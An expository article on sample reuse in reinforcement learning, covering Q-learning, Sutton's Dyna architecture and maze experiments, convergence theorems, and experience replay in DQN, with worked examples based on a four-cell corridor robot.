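# Learning from replayed and imagined experience in reinforcement learning

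## Reinforcement learning and its sources of training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward, that scores the result, and the agent adjusts its behaviour. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games, robots and industrial control.

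Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and an agent learns little from each event if it trains on it once and then discards it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on two ways to learn more from the same experience. The agent can store its experience and train on it again, which is called *experience replay*, or it can fit a model of its environment and train on experience that the model generates, which many researchers call *imagination*. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined acting, model learning and planning in one program, and Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992. Current systems, most of which use large neural networks, still use both ideas.

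### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with a charging dock just beyond D. The robot starts in A. In each cell it can go left or right, and going left in A leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the dock, which ends the trip, and 0 on every other step.

The cell is the robot's *state*, and left and right are its *actions*. One step of experience, called a *transition*, consists of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state, as in (C, right, 0, D). Formally, the task is a *Markov decision process*, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If the wheels slipped whenever the battery ran low, the cell and action alone would not determine these probabilities, so the designer would have to add the battery level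 to the state.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions in each state. It may involve chance: a common policy takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then, so that the robot keeps exploring. The robot's aim is a high *return*, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from A to the dock collects its only reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that takes two extra steps gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the discount alone makes the shorter route better.

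A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under some policy. A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the best policy for the corridor, Q(C, right) is 0.9, while Q(C, left) is 0.729, because stepping left adds two steps to the route. A robot with the correct Q-values for the best policy can follow that policy just by taking the action with the higher Q-value in each cell.

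### The Q-learning update

The robot does not start with those numbers and has to estimate them. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with one rule. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the agent sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and counts as zero if the trip has ended. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*. The whole bracket, target minus old estimate, is the *temporal-difference error*: the gap between what the agent expected before the step and what it expects one step later, with one real reward in hand.

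Suppose every Q-value starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the robot wanders until it reaches the dock. Every error on the way is zero except the last, which is 1, so Q(D, right) rises to 0.5 and no other value changes. On the next trip the robot walks straight to the dock. When it steps from C to D, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(C, right) rises to 0.225. If the robot keeps walking straight, non-zero values spread back one cell per trip, and A gets its first on the fourth trip.

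Suppose instead that the robot keeps its transitions from the first trip and, before moving again, reruns the update on the four rightward ones, from last to first. Q(D, right) rises to 0.75, Q(C, right) to about 0.34, Q(B, right) to 0.15 and Q(A, right) to 0.07. After a single trip, the highest-valued action in the start cell now leads towards the dock. The values are still far too low, but more passes over the same four transitions would bring them closer to the correct ones without the robot moving.

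The update has two properties that matter for everything built on it.

One is *bootstrapping*, which means that the target contains another estimate. The 0.45 above was computed from an estimate of 0.5 for D, which was only half the true value. The alternative is to wait until the trip ends and use the return the robot actually received. Bootstrapping allows learning after every step, or from a single transition with no record of what followed it, which makes isolated stored transitions useful. But an error in one estimate spreads to neighbouring estimates.

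Q-learning also works *off-policy*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes off-policy methods as those that learn about a target policy from data that a different policy produced, while on-policy methods evaluate and improve the policy that is generating the data. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the maximum value over the actions available in the next state. If the robot steps from C to D and then turns back to explore, the update for C still uses the value of the better action in D. The robot can therefore use records of its wandering to learn the value of walking straight, and it can still use a transition that it stored a thousand policy changes ago.

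When the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that every state–action pair keeps receiving updates and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Under the same conditions, Q-learning on transitions from a model converges to the optimal policy *for the model*. The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace tables. Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case as one of the field's practical weaknesses.

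### Why real transitions cost so much

A video game or physics simulator can generate a transition in very little computing time, so researchers can produce millions of trajectories at little expense. Many of the best-known results in reinforcement learning come from these settings.

Training data is hard to collect on physical robots. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a structured review, reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions before the policy is usable. At ten decisions a second, one million interactions take about 28 hours of continuous motion. This wears out the robot, which can also fall, hit something or apply a damaging torque as it explores.

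A simulator can be reset without physical work, but a robot in service has to be physically returned to its starting point before it can repeat a task. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) therefore counts robot time, wear and human attention against each practice attempt. Engineers can reduce some of the human attention needed by choosing tasks that undo one another. In one of the paper's examples, a group trained a dexterous robot hand this way without human resets, though the training still took over 60 hours of robot time.

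The amount of real-world training time a robot needs varies widely. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on data collection for robot learning, compares QT-Opt, a grasping system that took months of robot time across a fleet, with the later SERL and CQN, which trained in minutes on one robot. The comparison somewhat favors the later systems, since they learned from a narrow range of starting positions. *WorldSample* (2026) still calls the cost of physical trial and error the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning in real-world manipulation. That paper proposes a solution and so has some reason to emphasize the problem, but the long training times above support its claim.

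Some physical systems respond more slowly than robots. If the agent controls the temperature and stirring of a vat of bacteria, each transition takes as long as the bacteria take to respond, and a faster computer doesn't shorten that time.

These costs are the reason to care where a training transition comes from. There are three possible sources.

The agent collects *fresh real transitions* by acting in the environment with its current policy. These transitions are true samples of the environment and reflect the agent's current behavior, but collecting them has all the drawbacks just described.

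Stored real transitions are as accurate as new ones if the environment has not changed, and reusing them takes only memory and computation. But they cover only what the agent has already tried, with actions chosen by older policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that off-policy methods get more from each real step by reusing stored transitions for several updates, but risk errors where the value function extrapolates beyond the data. It recommends on-policy learning where simulation is cheap and, often, off-policy learning where robot time is expensive.

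*Model-generated transitions* come from a function that the agent has fitted to its real transitions. They can cover situations the agent has not experienced. If the corridor robot has never gone left in C, its store holds no data on that action, but the model will still predict the result. The prediction may be right, because the model has generalised from going left in B, or it may put the robot on the far side of a wall. The agent cannot tell from the generated transition alone whether it is wrong.

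A hand-built simulator and the rules of chess are also models in the broad sense, but people supply them in advance. Imagined experience causes difficulties mainly when the agent has to learn the model from the same scarce data that the imagined experience is meant to supplement.

### Real steps and planning steps

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) presents a generic algorithm that fits all three sources into one loop. The agent repeats two phases K times.

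1. **Interaction, M times.** The agent chooses an action with its current policy and observes the reward and next state. It uses the transition to update its model, and may also use it to update its values and policy directly.
2. **Planning, P times.** The agent draws a state and an action from some sampling procedure, obtains a reward and next state from the model, and updates its values and policy with the result.

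The number of real interactions is K × M, whatever the size of P. Increasing P therefore adds computation without the wear and resets that come with more real steps. *Sample efficiency* is how much an agent learns per real environment step, so it does not count this computation.

Several well-known algorithms are settings of this loop:

| Algorithm | M | P | Source of planning transitions | Direct update from fresh transitions? |
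|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | any | 0 | none | yes |
| Dyna-Q | 1 | set by the designer | learned model | yes |
| DQN | 4 | 32 | replay buffer | no |

When P is zero, the agent never uses a model, and the algorithm is *model-free*. Dyna-Q, the simplest member of the Dyna family, applies the same Q-learning rule in both phases. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind researchers trained to play Atari video games, stores each new transition in a *replay buffer* and learns only from batches drawn from that buffer, so all its learning happens in the planning phase.

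In its original setting, DQN ran for 50 million interactions, which meant 12.5 million rounds of the loop and 400 million replayed transitions, or about eight for every real step. Van Hasselt and colleagues count P in single transitions, but DQN makes only one update with each batch of 32. By the other common measure, training updates per real step, its figure is therefore only one quarter. Published figures can be compared directly only if they use the same measure.

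DQN is an awkward fit for this table, as van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge, because people do not usually think of a replay buffer as a model. They justify including it by defining *planning* as any computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without consuming additional data, and *learning* as updates that depend on newly observed experience. By that definition, the corridor robot was planning when it reran its four transitions. A narrower usage reserves *planning* for computation with a model that can be queried about any state. This reflects a real difference, since a buffer has no data on states it does not contain. But the broad definition groups methods by what they do for the agent, and replay and model-based planning are closely alike in that respect. In a small grid world, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a replay agent and a Dyna-Q agent with a neural-network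 model improved in much the same way as the number of updates per real step increased.

### Planning ahead of time and at the moment of choice

All the planning in the loop above is *background planning*. The updates change a stored policy or value function for states throughout the environment, and when the agent acts, it looks up the result. *Decision-time planning* starts from the agent's current state. The agent uses a model to look ahead along possible sequences of actions, picks one action, and typically discards the rest of the computation. Chess programs work this way, and so does model-predictive control in engineering, where a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of the plan.

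Van Hasselt and colleagues tried a simple version in a grid world of four rooms. Their agent learned Q-values by ordinary Q-learning, along with a table that predicted the outcome of each action. Before each move, it used the table to search ahead to a fixed depth and used its Q-values to evaluate the end of each branch. With deeper search, the agent needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes.

A plain replay buffer can hardly do this, because in a rich environment the current state will usually not be in the buffer, and if it is, the buffer holds only the one continuation that happened.

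The two kinds of planning also respond differently to a bad model. Suppose the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist. An agent that plans at decision time walks to the supposed shortcut, finds a wall, and can use that transition to correct the model. An agent that plans in the background has already updated its values as if the shortcut existed, perhaps for many states, and has to unlearn them. However, planning at decision time requires a search at every move, which takes time. A chess program can spend minutes on a move, but a robot that is losing its balance needs a policy it can use immediately. Many systems combine the two, using background training to learn the values and a short search to refine the choice.

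### Two meanings of "offline"

An agent that trains between its real actions is learning offline in the sense that, for the moment, it has stopped collecting data. Its planning phase ends, it acts again, and new transitions come in. *Offline reinforcement learning*, as the name of a research field, means something stricter. The learner receives a fixed log of transitions and can never add to it. In terms of the loop, M is zero from the start and only the planning phase remains. (*Off-policy* sounds similar but refers to which policy produced the data. DQN learns off-policy while it continues to play.)

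The corridor example shows why it matters whether the learner can still collect new data. Suppose the robot's value function wrongly gives going left in D a value of 2, more than any return the corridor can yield. Because the Q-learning target takes a maximum, further updates spread the error to C and then B. A robot that still acts will eventually reach D, turn left, and arrive in C with no reward. It stores that transition, and its next updates start to lower the estimate. If the learner has only a log in which nobody ever went left in D, no update corrects the estimate, and the error is discovered only when the finished policy runs on a real robot.

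## The Dyna loop of acting, modelling and planning

Dyna is a family of programs that use the same update rule on real and imagined transitions to improve the agent's values or policy. Sutton (1990) presented two versions in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* and tested them on a navigation task.

### From dynamic programming to Dyna

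Dyna takes its central calculation from *dynamic programming*, which Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s as a way of computing the best behaviour from a complete model of a task. Under the best behaviour, the value V of every state s satisfies

V(s) = max E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where the maximum runs over the available actions and E averages over the possible outcomes of each. Dynamic programming starts from arbitrary values, picks a state, works out the right-hand side with the model and stores the result as the new V(s). It repeats this for state after state until the values settle. Each calculation looks only one action ahead, but V(s′) already sums up what lies beyond s′, so many such calculations together give the same answer as a very deep search.

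*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton's summary of the Dyna results, called this *relaxation planning*. It suits an agent that has to keep acting, because the agent can stop planning at any moment and resume later. It also handles chance well because it considers one action at a time, whereas a search through whole sequences of actions has to consider an enormous number of them when each action can have several outcomes.

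Dynamic programming needs someone to supply a model, so it is not a learning method. Q-learning needs no model because it replaces the average over outcomes with one real outcome. Dyna fits a model to those same real outcomes and then draws further samples from it. The update needs only a single transition, so it works the same way whether the transition comes from the world or the model. Sutton did not present the general idea as new. He credited Paul Werbos with arguing in 1987 for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming, and cited several earlier programs that added a world model to a reinforcement learner.

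The two versions differ in what they store. *Dyna-AHC*, named after the earlier adaptive heuristic critic method, keeps a value function and a separate policy. After each real or imagined transition, it moves the value of the starting state towards r + γV(s′), and uses the difference between that target and the old value to strengthen or weaken the policy's tendency to take that action. This approximates *policy iteration*, a form of dynamic programming that alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, so Sutton also called it Dyna-PI. *Dyna-Q* keeps only Q-values, which the agent can use to find both the value of a state and the best action in it.

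Both versions plan only in the background. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton's short 1991 account, describes execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action. The design also does not distinguish training from use. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme, keeps this principle under the name *temporal uniformity*. It allows no special training periods, and an agent that learns or plans does so on every time step.

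### Tabular Dyna-Q, line by line

The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* gives Dyna-Q in its simplest form, with one table for the Q-values and another for the model. The agent repeats these lines for as long as it runs:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and next state s′.
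4. Update Q(s, a) with the Q-learning rule.
5. Record the outcome in the model: Model(s, a) ← r, s′.
6. Repeat k times: pick at random a state visited before and an action already taken there, look up the recorded reward and next state, and apply the rule from line 4 to them.

Lines 1 to 4 are ordinary Q-learning. Model learning happens only in line 5, which stores one outcome for each state–action pair and overwrites any earlier one. This is correct only if the world is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

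In line 6, the agent queries the model only about pairs it has tried, so the model always has a recorded outcome to return. However, it cannot predict anything the agent has not experienced. The main difference between this model and a plain log of transitions is that the model keeps only the latest outcome for each pair, which matters when the environment changes.

Choosing which pair to update in line 6 is called *search control*, and here it is a simple random draw. Lines 1 to 5 take very little computation, so planning can use the time left before the next action. A designer can therefore choose a larger k if the computer is faster or the environment allows more time between actions.

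### The corridor after one trip

The corridor robot from the earlier example still uses γ = 0.9, but its step size is now 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target. All Q-values start at zero, and on its first trip the robot happens to walk straight to the dock.

The first three steps earn no reward and lead to cells whose values are still zero, so neither direct nor planned updates change anything. The fourth step earns a reward of 1, and Q(D, right) becomes 1. Plain Q-learning has now learned only the last step. Even if the robot walked straight to the dock every time, it would need nine more real steps to carry a value back to A, the last being the first step of its fourth trip.

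Dyna-Q has also recorded four transitions. Three planning updates on them are enough to finish the job:

| Remembered pair | Target | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| (C, right) | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| (B, right) | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| (A, right) | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.729 |

These are the correct values under the best policy, and the robot has not taken another real step.

With random search control, the three updates seldom come up in a row. At first only a draw of (C, right) changes anything, then only (B, right), then only (A, right). Each draw has a one in four chance of picking the pair needed next, so the values take 12 planning updates on average to reach A. The planning after the fourth step has about a 47% chance of updating A when k = 10, and almost certainly does so when k = 100. Updating the pairs in the right order would take only three updates, and the difference grows with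 the size of the world.

### The 1990 maze experiment

Sutton's first test used a maze on a 6-by-9 grid with some cells blocked. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and stayed where it was if it ran into a barrier or the edge. Entering the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. Every other step earned 0. The agent knew none of this in advance.

This test used Dyna-AHC, not Dyna-Q. For each real step, the system took k imagined ones, with k set to 0, 10 or 100. Sutton averaged the results over 100 runs. Trips became much shorter even without planning (k = 0), but they shortened far faster with it. With k = 100, the agent had generally found and was following the optimal path by its fourth trip.

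The paper also shows the policies halfway through the second trip. The agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal, because each trip added just one step to its policy. The agent with k = 100 had also learned only that step on its first trip, but by the middle of the second it had found good actions for much of the maze. By the end of that trip, its policy would reach almost back to the start.

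*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports a similar experiment with Dyna-Q itself, in a maze with 47 open cells, averaged over 30 repetitions. The first trip took about 1,700 steps for every value of k, since no agent could plan towards a goal it had not yet found. After that, the agent without planning needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance, while agents with k = 5 and k = 50 needed about five and three. The step size and exploration rate were those that worked best for the agent without planning, so poor tuning does not explain why it learned more slowly.

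Dyna saves real steps by doing more computation. At k = 50, a first trip of 1,700 steps involves 85,000 planning updates, and all but the last 50 only copy zeros from one cell to another. The comparison also somewhat favours planning, because the one-step update carries a reward backwards slowly. A model-free method that updated several preceding steps at once would have narrowed the gap, but it would still have had to wait for the next real trip to learn more, while the planning agent could keep improving after every step.

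### When the maze changes

A learned model can become wrong if the environment changes after the agent records it. Sutton tested this in two changing mazes with three agents: Dyna-AHC, ordinary Dyna-Q, and a modified version of Dyna-Q called *Dyna-Q+*. All three took ten imagined steps for each real one.

In the *blocking* test, the maze had a short path to the goal for the first 1,000 steps. Sutton then closed it, opened a longer one, and let the agents run for another 2,000 steps. Over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC collected almost no further reward.

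The old path was good enough that the agents kept trying to use it, so they discovered the barrier at once, but they took longer to unlearn the old values. Suppose a door closes between C and D in the corridor. The robot tries to go right in C and stays where it is, and line 5 corrects the model immediately. But the target for Q(C, right) is now 0.9 times the best value in C, which is still the old 0.9, so the estimate falls only to 0.81. The next update on that pair lowers it to 0.729. Without planning, the robot would have to hit the door again for each such reduction, but planning can make these updates using the corrected entry in the model.

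Sutton does not fully explain why Dyna-AHC failed to recover, but the way it generated imagined experience probably contributed. Dyna-AHC chose imagined actions with its current policy, so once that policy strongly favoured the closed path, most of the imagined steps followed that path. The Dyna-Q agents chose imagined actions at random, so they kept planning over the alternatives. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports a similar test in which an agent of the Dyna-AHC type also finds the new opening after a while. Sutton described his own comparison as tentative and called for further results.

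In the harder *shortcut* test, only a long path was open at first, and all three agents had learned it by step 3,000. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the long one open. Dyna-AHC and ordinary Dyna-Q kept using the long path at the same rate as before, and only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut.

An outdated model is harder to correct when it is pessimistic than when it is optimistic. If the model predicts a path that no longer exists, the agent tries to follow it and finds the mistake. But if the model contains a wall that has since been removed, the agent keeps taking the longer path around it, earns its usual reward and never collects the transition that would correct the model. More planning makes this worse by reinforcing the agent's choice of the longer path. Occasional random actions are unlikely to help when the agent would have to take many of them in a row to reach the opening.

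Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions that the agent has not tried recently. It records n, the number of time steps since it last took action a in state s in the real world, and changes the update to

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + κ√n + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where κ (kappa) is a small constant. The longer an action goes untried, the likelier it is that the model's record of it is out of date, and the larger its bonus. The square root grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. However good the usual route is, the bonus on a neglected action eventually outweighs it.

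Because the bonus is part of the update, planning spreads it backwards as it does a reward. The bonus for a neglected action ten steps away raises the values of the nine steps leading to it, so the agent will walk the whole way to test it. This is how Dyna-Q+ came to cross the maze and try a place where its model still had a wall. Sutton also let the Dyna-Q agents simulate actions they had never tried, modelled as earning no reward and leaving the state unchanged. Without this, planning could not have spread a bonus from an untried action.

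These tests make the agent lose some reward. In the corridor, going left in A wastes a step, so its value is about 0.656, compared with 0.729 for going right. If κ is 0.01 and no other action carries a bonus, the bonus for going left exceeds the difference after 54 steps. The robot then bumps into the end wall, which resets the count, and repeats this about every 54 steps for as long as it runs.

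In Sutton's experiments, Dyna-Q+ learned the original routes faster than the other agents, presumably because the bonus made it search the maze more systematically. But it earned reward at a slightly lower rate over the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut test. Sutton concluded that Dyna-Q+ will eventually do worse than ordinary Dyna-Q in a world that never changes and far better in one that does. No fixed κ suits both, and the agent does not know in advance which kind of world it is in. Sutton suggested that a second learning process might adjust κ to match how changeable the world is, but did not test one.

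### What the tabular guarantee covers

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved the convergence theorem on which tabular planning relies. It applies to a world with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. If the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, they converge to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that for every state–action pair

Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

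where αᵢ, at least 0 and less than 1, is the step size at the i-th update of that pair. The first sum can be infinite only if the updates never stop, and it lets them overcome any starting error, however large. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation in the outcomes to average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. The constant step size of 1 in the corridor example does not, and works there only because nothing in the corridor is random.

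*Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* traces the result mainly to a *contraction* property of the underlying calculation. If an agent could update every pair using the true probabilities, each round would multiply the largest error in the table by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds would reduce that error to less than a tenth of its starting size. Q-learning makes noisy versions of these updates, and its shrinking step sizes average out the noise.

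As Watkins and Dayan point out, the theorem does not require each update to start in the state where the previous one ended. An agent can therefore meet the conditions by drawing scattered state-action pairs from a model, and the proof then applies with the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the world's. If planning keeps updating every pair with suitable step sizes, the Q-values converge to the optimal values *of the model*. The guarantee extends to the world only if the model is right, because further planning with a wrong model brings the Q-values closer to the wrong values.

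A model built only from real transitions can still be wrong. Watkins and Dayan note that an agent can remember its experiences and use them repeatedly, but that this biases learning towards the sample it collected. In the limit of endless reuse, the agent finds the best actions for that sample rather than for the actual environment.

Suppose the door of the charging dock opens on only one attempt in five, and otherwise the robot stays in D. Going right in D is then worth about 0.71. If the robot has tried once and succeeded, the door always opens in its model, and planning makes the value of going right converge to 1. If its latest attempt failed, line 5 of Dyna-Q has overwritten the success, so the model contains no reward and planning drives every value towards zero.

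The remedy is to count outcomes instead of storing the last one, so that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as real data accumulates. Gullapalli and Barto, in *Convergence of Indirect Adaptive Asynchronous Value Iteration Algorithms*, proved in 1993 that planning can then reach the true optimum even though it starts while the model is still wrong. Their theorem has three conditions:

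- The planning method would converge if it had the true model.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often in the real world.
- The model's estimates stay bounded and converge to the true values with probability 1.

If the second condition holds, simple counting satisfies the third. The proof uses the contraction again. Once the model is nearly right, its optimal values are close to the true ones, and each further update moves the table's values towards them.

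The theorem covers methods that average over all the outcomes in the model. Dyna-Q samples one outcome at a time, so the theorem applies to its close relatives but not to Dyna-Q itself. The requirement to try every action forever also conflicts with earning as much reward as possible. Gullapalli and Barto acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it, while Dyna-Q+ settles it with a constant chosen by hand. Both theorems assume a world whose probabilities never change, so neither applies to the blocked path or the shortcut.

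### Sutton's list of limitations

Sutton named four limitations of the 1990 results. The mazes had so few states and actions that tables could hold everything and the agent could explore every cell. The agent always knew which state it was in. Search control was trivial, since the agent chose at random what to imagine. Every task had a goal state that ended the trip.

Sutton regarded these as limits of the experiments and not of Dyna, because the loop does not require a small maze or a table. The guarantees, however, do depend on tables. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of storing the values, and Gullapalli and Barto restrict their theorem to look-up tables. A task whose states are camera images has too many states for any table. The agent then has to use the states it has seen to estimate values for those it has not, usually with a neural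 network, and errors in those estimates can grow instead of shrinking.

In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1991) wrote that large tasks would have to rely on supervised learning, which fits a function to examples, and that the approach was significantly limited by what those methods could do.

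## Experience replay and how often stored data can be reused

A neural network computes all its Q-values from one shared set of weights, so an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. The mix of transitions used for training can therefore determine whether the agent learns at all, whereas in tabular Q-learning it affects only how fast the values converge, as long as every state–action pair keeps receiving updates. Experience replay gives the designer some control over this mix, because the agent trains on transitions drawn from a store instead of on the most recent one.

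### Lin's replayed lessons

Long-Ji Lin reported tests of experience replay in 1991, in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and gave a fuller account in 1992, in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. In the tests, a simulated agent had to collect 15 pieces of food on a 25-by-25 grid while four enemies chased it. The agent saw only its surroundings, encoded as 145 inputs to small neural networks. It stored each complete play as a *lesson*. After every play it replayed between 4 and 12 of its latest 100 lessons, favouring the newest, and worked through each from the last step to the first so that information about rewards reached earlier steps quickly.

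Lin repeated the experiment seven times, with 300 training environments each time. Replay made both Q-learning and an actor-critic method (which, like Dyna-AHC, stores a separate policy) learn significantly faster, but it did not significantly change their final performance.

Lin, like Watkins and Dayan, warned against reusing the same experience too often. If an action would probably bring a penalty but happens to escape it once, a network that trains repeatedly on that one experience will learn that the action is safe. Lin therefore limited the number of lessons per play and lowered the limit as training went on. Replay also requires a fairly stable environment, because old transitions mislead the agent once the environment's rules change.

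### The replay buffer in DQN

Replay attracted little attention until Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train DQN on raw screen images. With the same network design and settings for all seven Atari games tested, DQN beat every earlier learning method on six of them and a human expert on three.

DQN repeats the following steps. They include a *target network*, which DeepMind added in 2015.

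1. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one, and observe the reward and the next screen.
2. Insert the transition into the replay buffer. If the buffer is full, delete the oldest transition.
3. After every fourth action, draw a *minibatch* of 32 transitions from the buffer, each with equal probability.
4. For each of the 32, compute the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or just r if the game ended there.
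5. Adjust the network's weights θ slightly to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the minibatch.
6. After every C updates, copy θ into θ⁻.

The target network, an older copy of the main network with weights θ⁻, supplies the targets. Without it, an update that raises Q(s, a) often also raises the values for the next screen, because the two screens are very similar. This raises the target, and both can keep rising. Keeping the targets fixed between copies makes this less likely.

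DQN's buffer holds one million transitions. The agent shrinks each screen to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, so a million screens take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the buffer covers about 18.5 hours of play.

Since DQN replays eight transitions for every real step, it replays each one about eight times on average before deleting it, whatever the size of the buffer. A larger buffer only spreads these replays over a longer period. With a buffer of one million transitions, the agent takes about 125,000 actions on average before it first trains on a new transition, which is more than two hours of play.

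Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that sampling transitions uniformly and deleting the oldest first both ignore how important a transition is. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) sampled some transitions more often than others, and beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

### Reuse and shuffling

Experience replay lets a network learn from each transition in several updates, so it needs less data. It also breaks the correlation between successive samples.

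Consecutive screens of a video game are nearly identical, so a long run of updates on them pushes the weights the same way each time, and the network fits the current scene at the expense of the rest of the game. The agent's own choices make this worse. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the network rates moving left as the best action, most of the new data comes from the left-hand side. If the best action then switches to moving right, the data switches too, and the weights can swing back and forth or diverge. A minibatch drawn at random from 18 hours of stored play mixes many scenes and past policies, so no single stretch of play dominates the update.

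DeepMind ran DQN on five games with and without replay and with and without the target network, for 10 million frames per run. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce the scores, rounded:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
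| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone did better than the target network alone on every game except Seaquest. DeepMind tried three learning rates for every combination and reported the highest average score, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably does not explain the differences. However, switching off replay removes both reuse and shuffling, so we cannot tell from these scores which mattered more.

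An experiment in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) separates the effects of reuse and variety more clearly. Several agents trained a small network on a grid world, using buffers of different sizes. All of them sampled minibatches of ten transitions at every step, so they reused their data about equally. The agent with a buffer of 10,000 learned fast, but the one with a buffer of 100 learned nothing, probably because the last 100 steps cover little more than one stretch of wandering and so lack variety. An agent that trained only on its newest transition also learned nothing. But in a simulated moon landing, the agent that used only its newest transition was among the best, so correlated data does not always prevent a network from learning.

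### Why replay needs an off-policy learner

Most of the buffer comes from policies that the agent no longer follows. Suppose the corridor robot used to go left in C half the time and now always goes right. If it stores one value per cell for its current policy, V(C) should be 0.9. But half its stored transitions from C lead back to B, with a target of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Replaying all of them pulls V(C) towards the average of 0.9 and 0.729, about 0.81, even though the robot no longer goes left. Q-learning avoids this because it is off-policy and keeps a separate value for each action, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose it for DQN.

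Lin dealt with the problem by skipping stored actions that the current policy would rarely choose. The actor-critic agents were sensitive to the cut-off and did best when they skipped every action with a probability below 20%. The Q-learning agents did about equally well with cut-offs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Without any cut-off, even the Q-learning agents performed badly. Lin attributed this to the shared weights, because training on many bad actions in a row can drag down the estimates for good ones. DQN has no cut-off, which may work because its shuffled minibatches seldom contain a long run of bad actions.

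Old data still has drawbacks for an off-policy learner. The network uses part of its limited capacity on states that only a poorly trained agent would reach. Training can also become unstable, because combining a neural network (or another function fitted to data) with bootstrapping and off-policy data can make value estimates grow without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues discuss this combination, which is usually called the *deadly triad*.

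### Buffer size and the age of the data

Many later projects copied DQN's buffer size of one million transitions without testing it. Zhang and Sutton tried sizes from 100 to one million on a grid world. Agents that kept their Q-values in a table learned fastest with the smallest buffer. Agents that used a neural network did best with a medium-sized buffer, and those with buffers of 100,000 or more never found the best route.

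They attribute the harm to delay. If the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions, the chance that it replays a new one within k steps (with k no larger than m) is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

For k = 1,000, this probability is 63% when m is 1,000 and only 0.1% when m is one million. With a large buffer, a rare but important event therefore takes a long time to affect the agent's behaviour, and so the data it collects next. Zhang and Sutton's remedy, *combined experience replay*, puts the newest transition into every minibatch. It greatly helped agents with large buffers in the grid world and improved results on the moon-landing task, but it made little difference in the Atari game Pong. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used differential equations to model how buffer size affects learning speed, and proposed an algorithm that adjusts the size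 during training.

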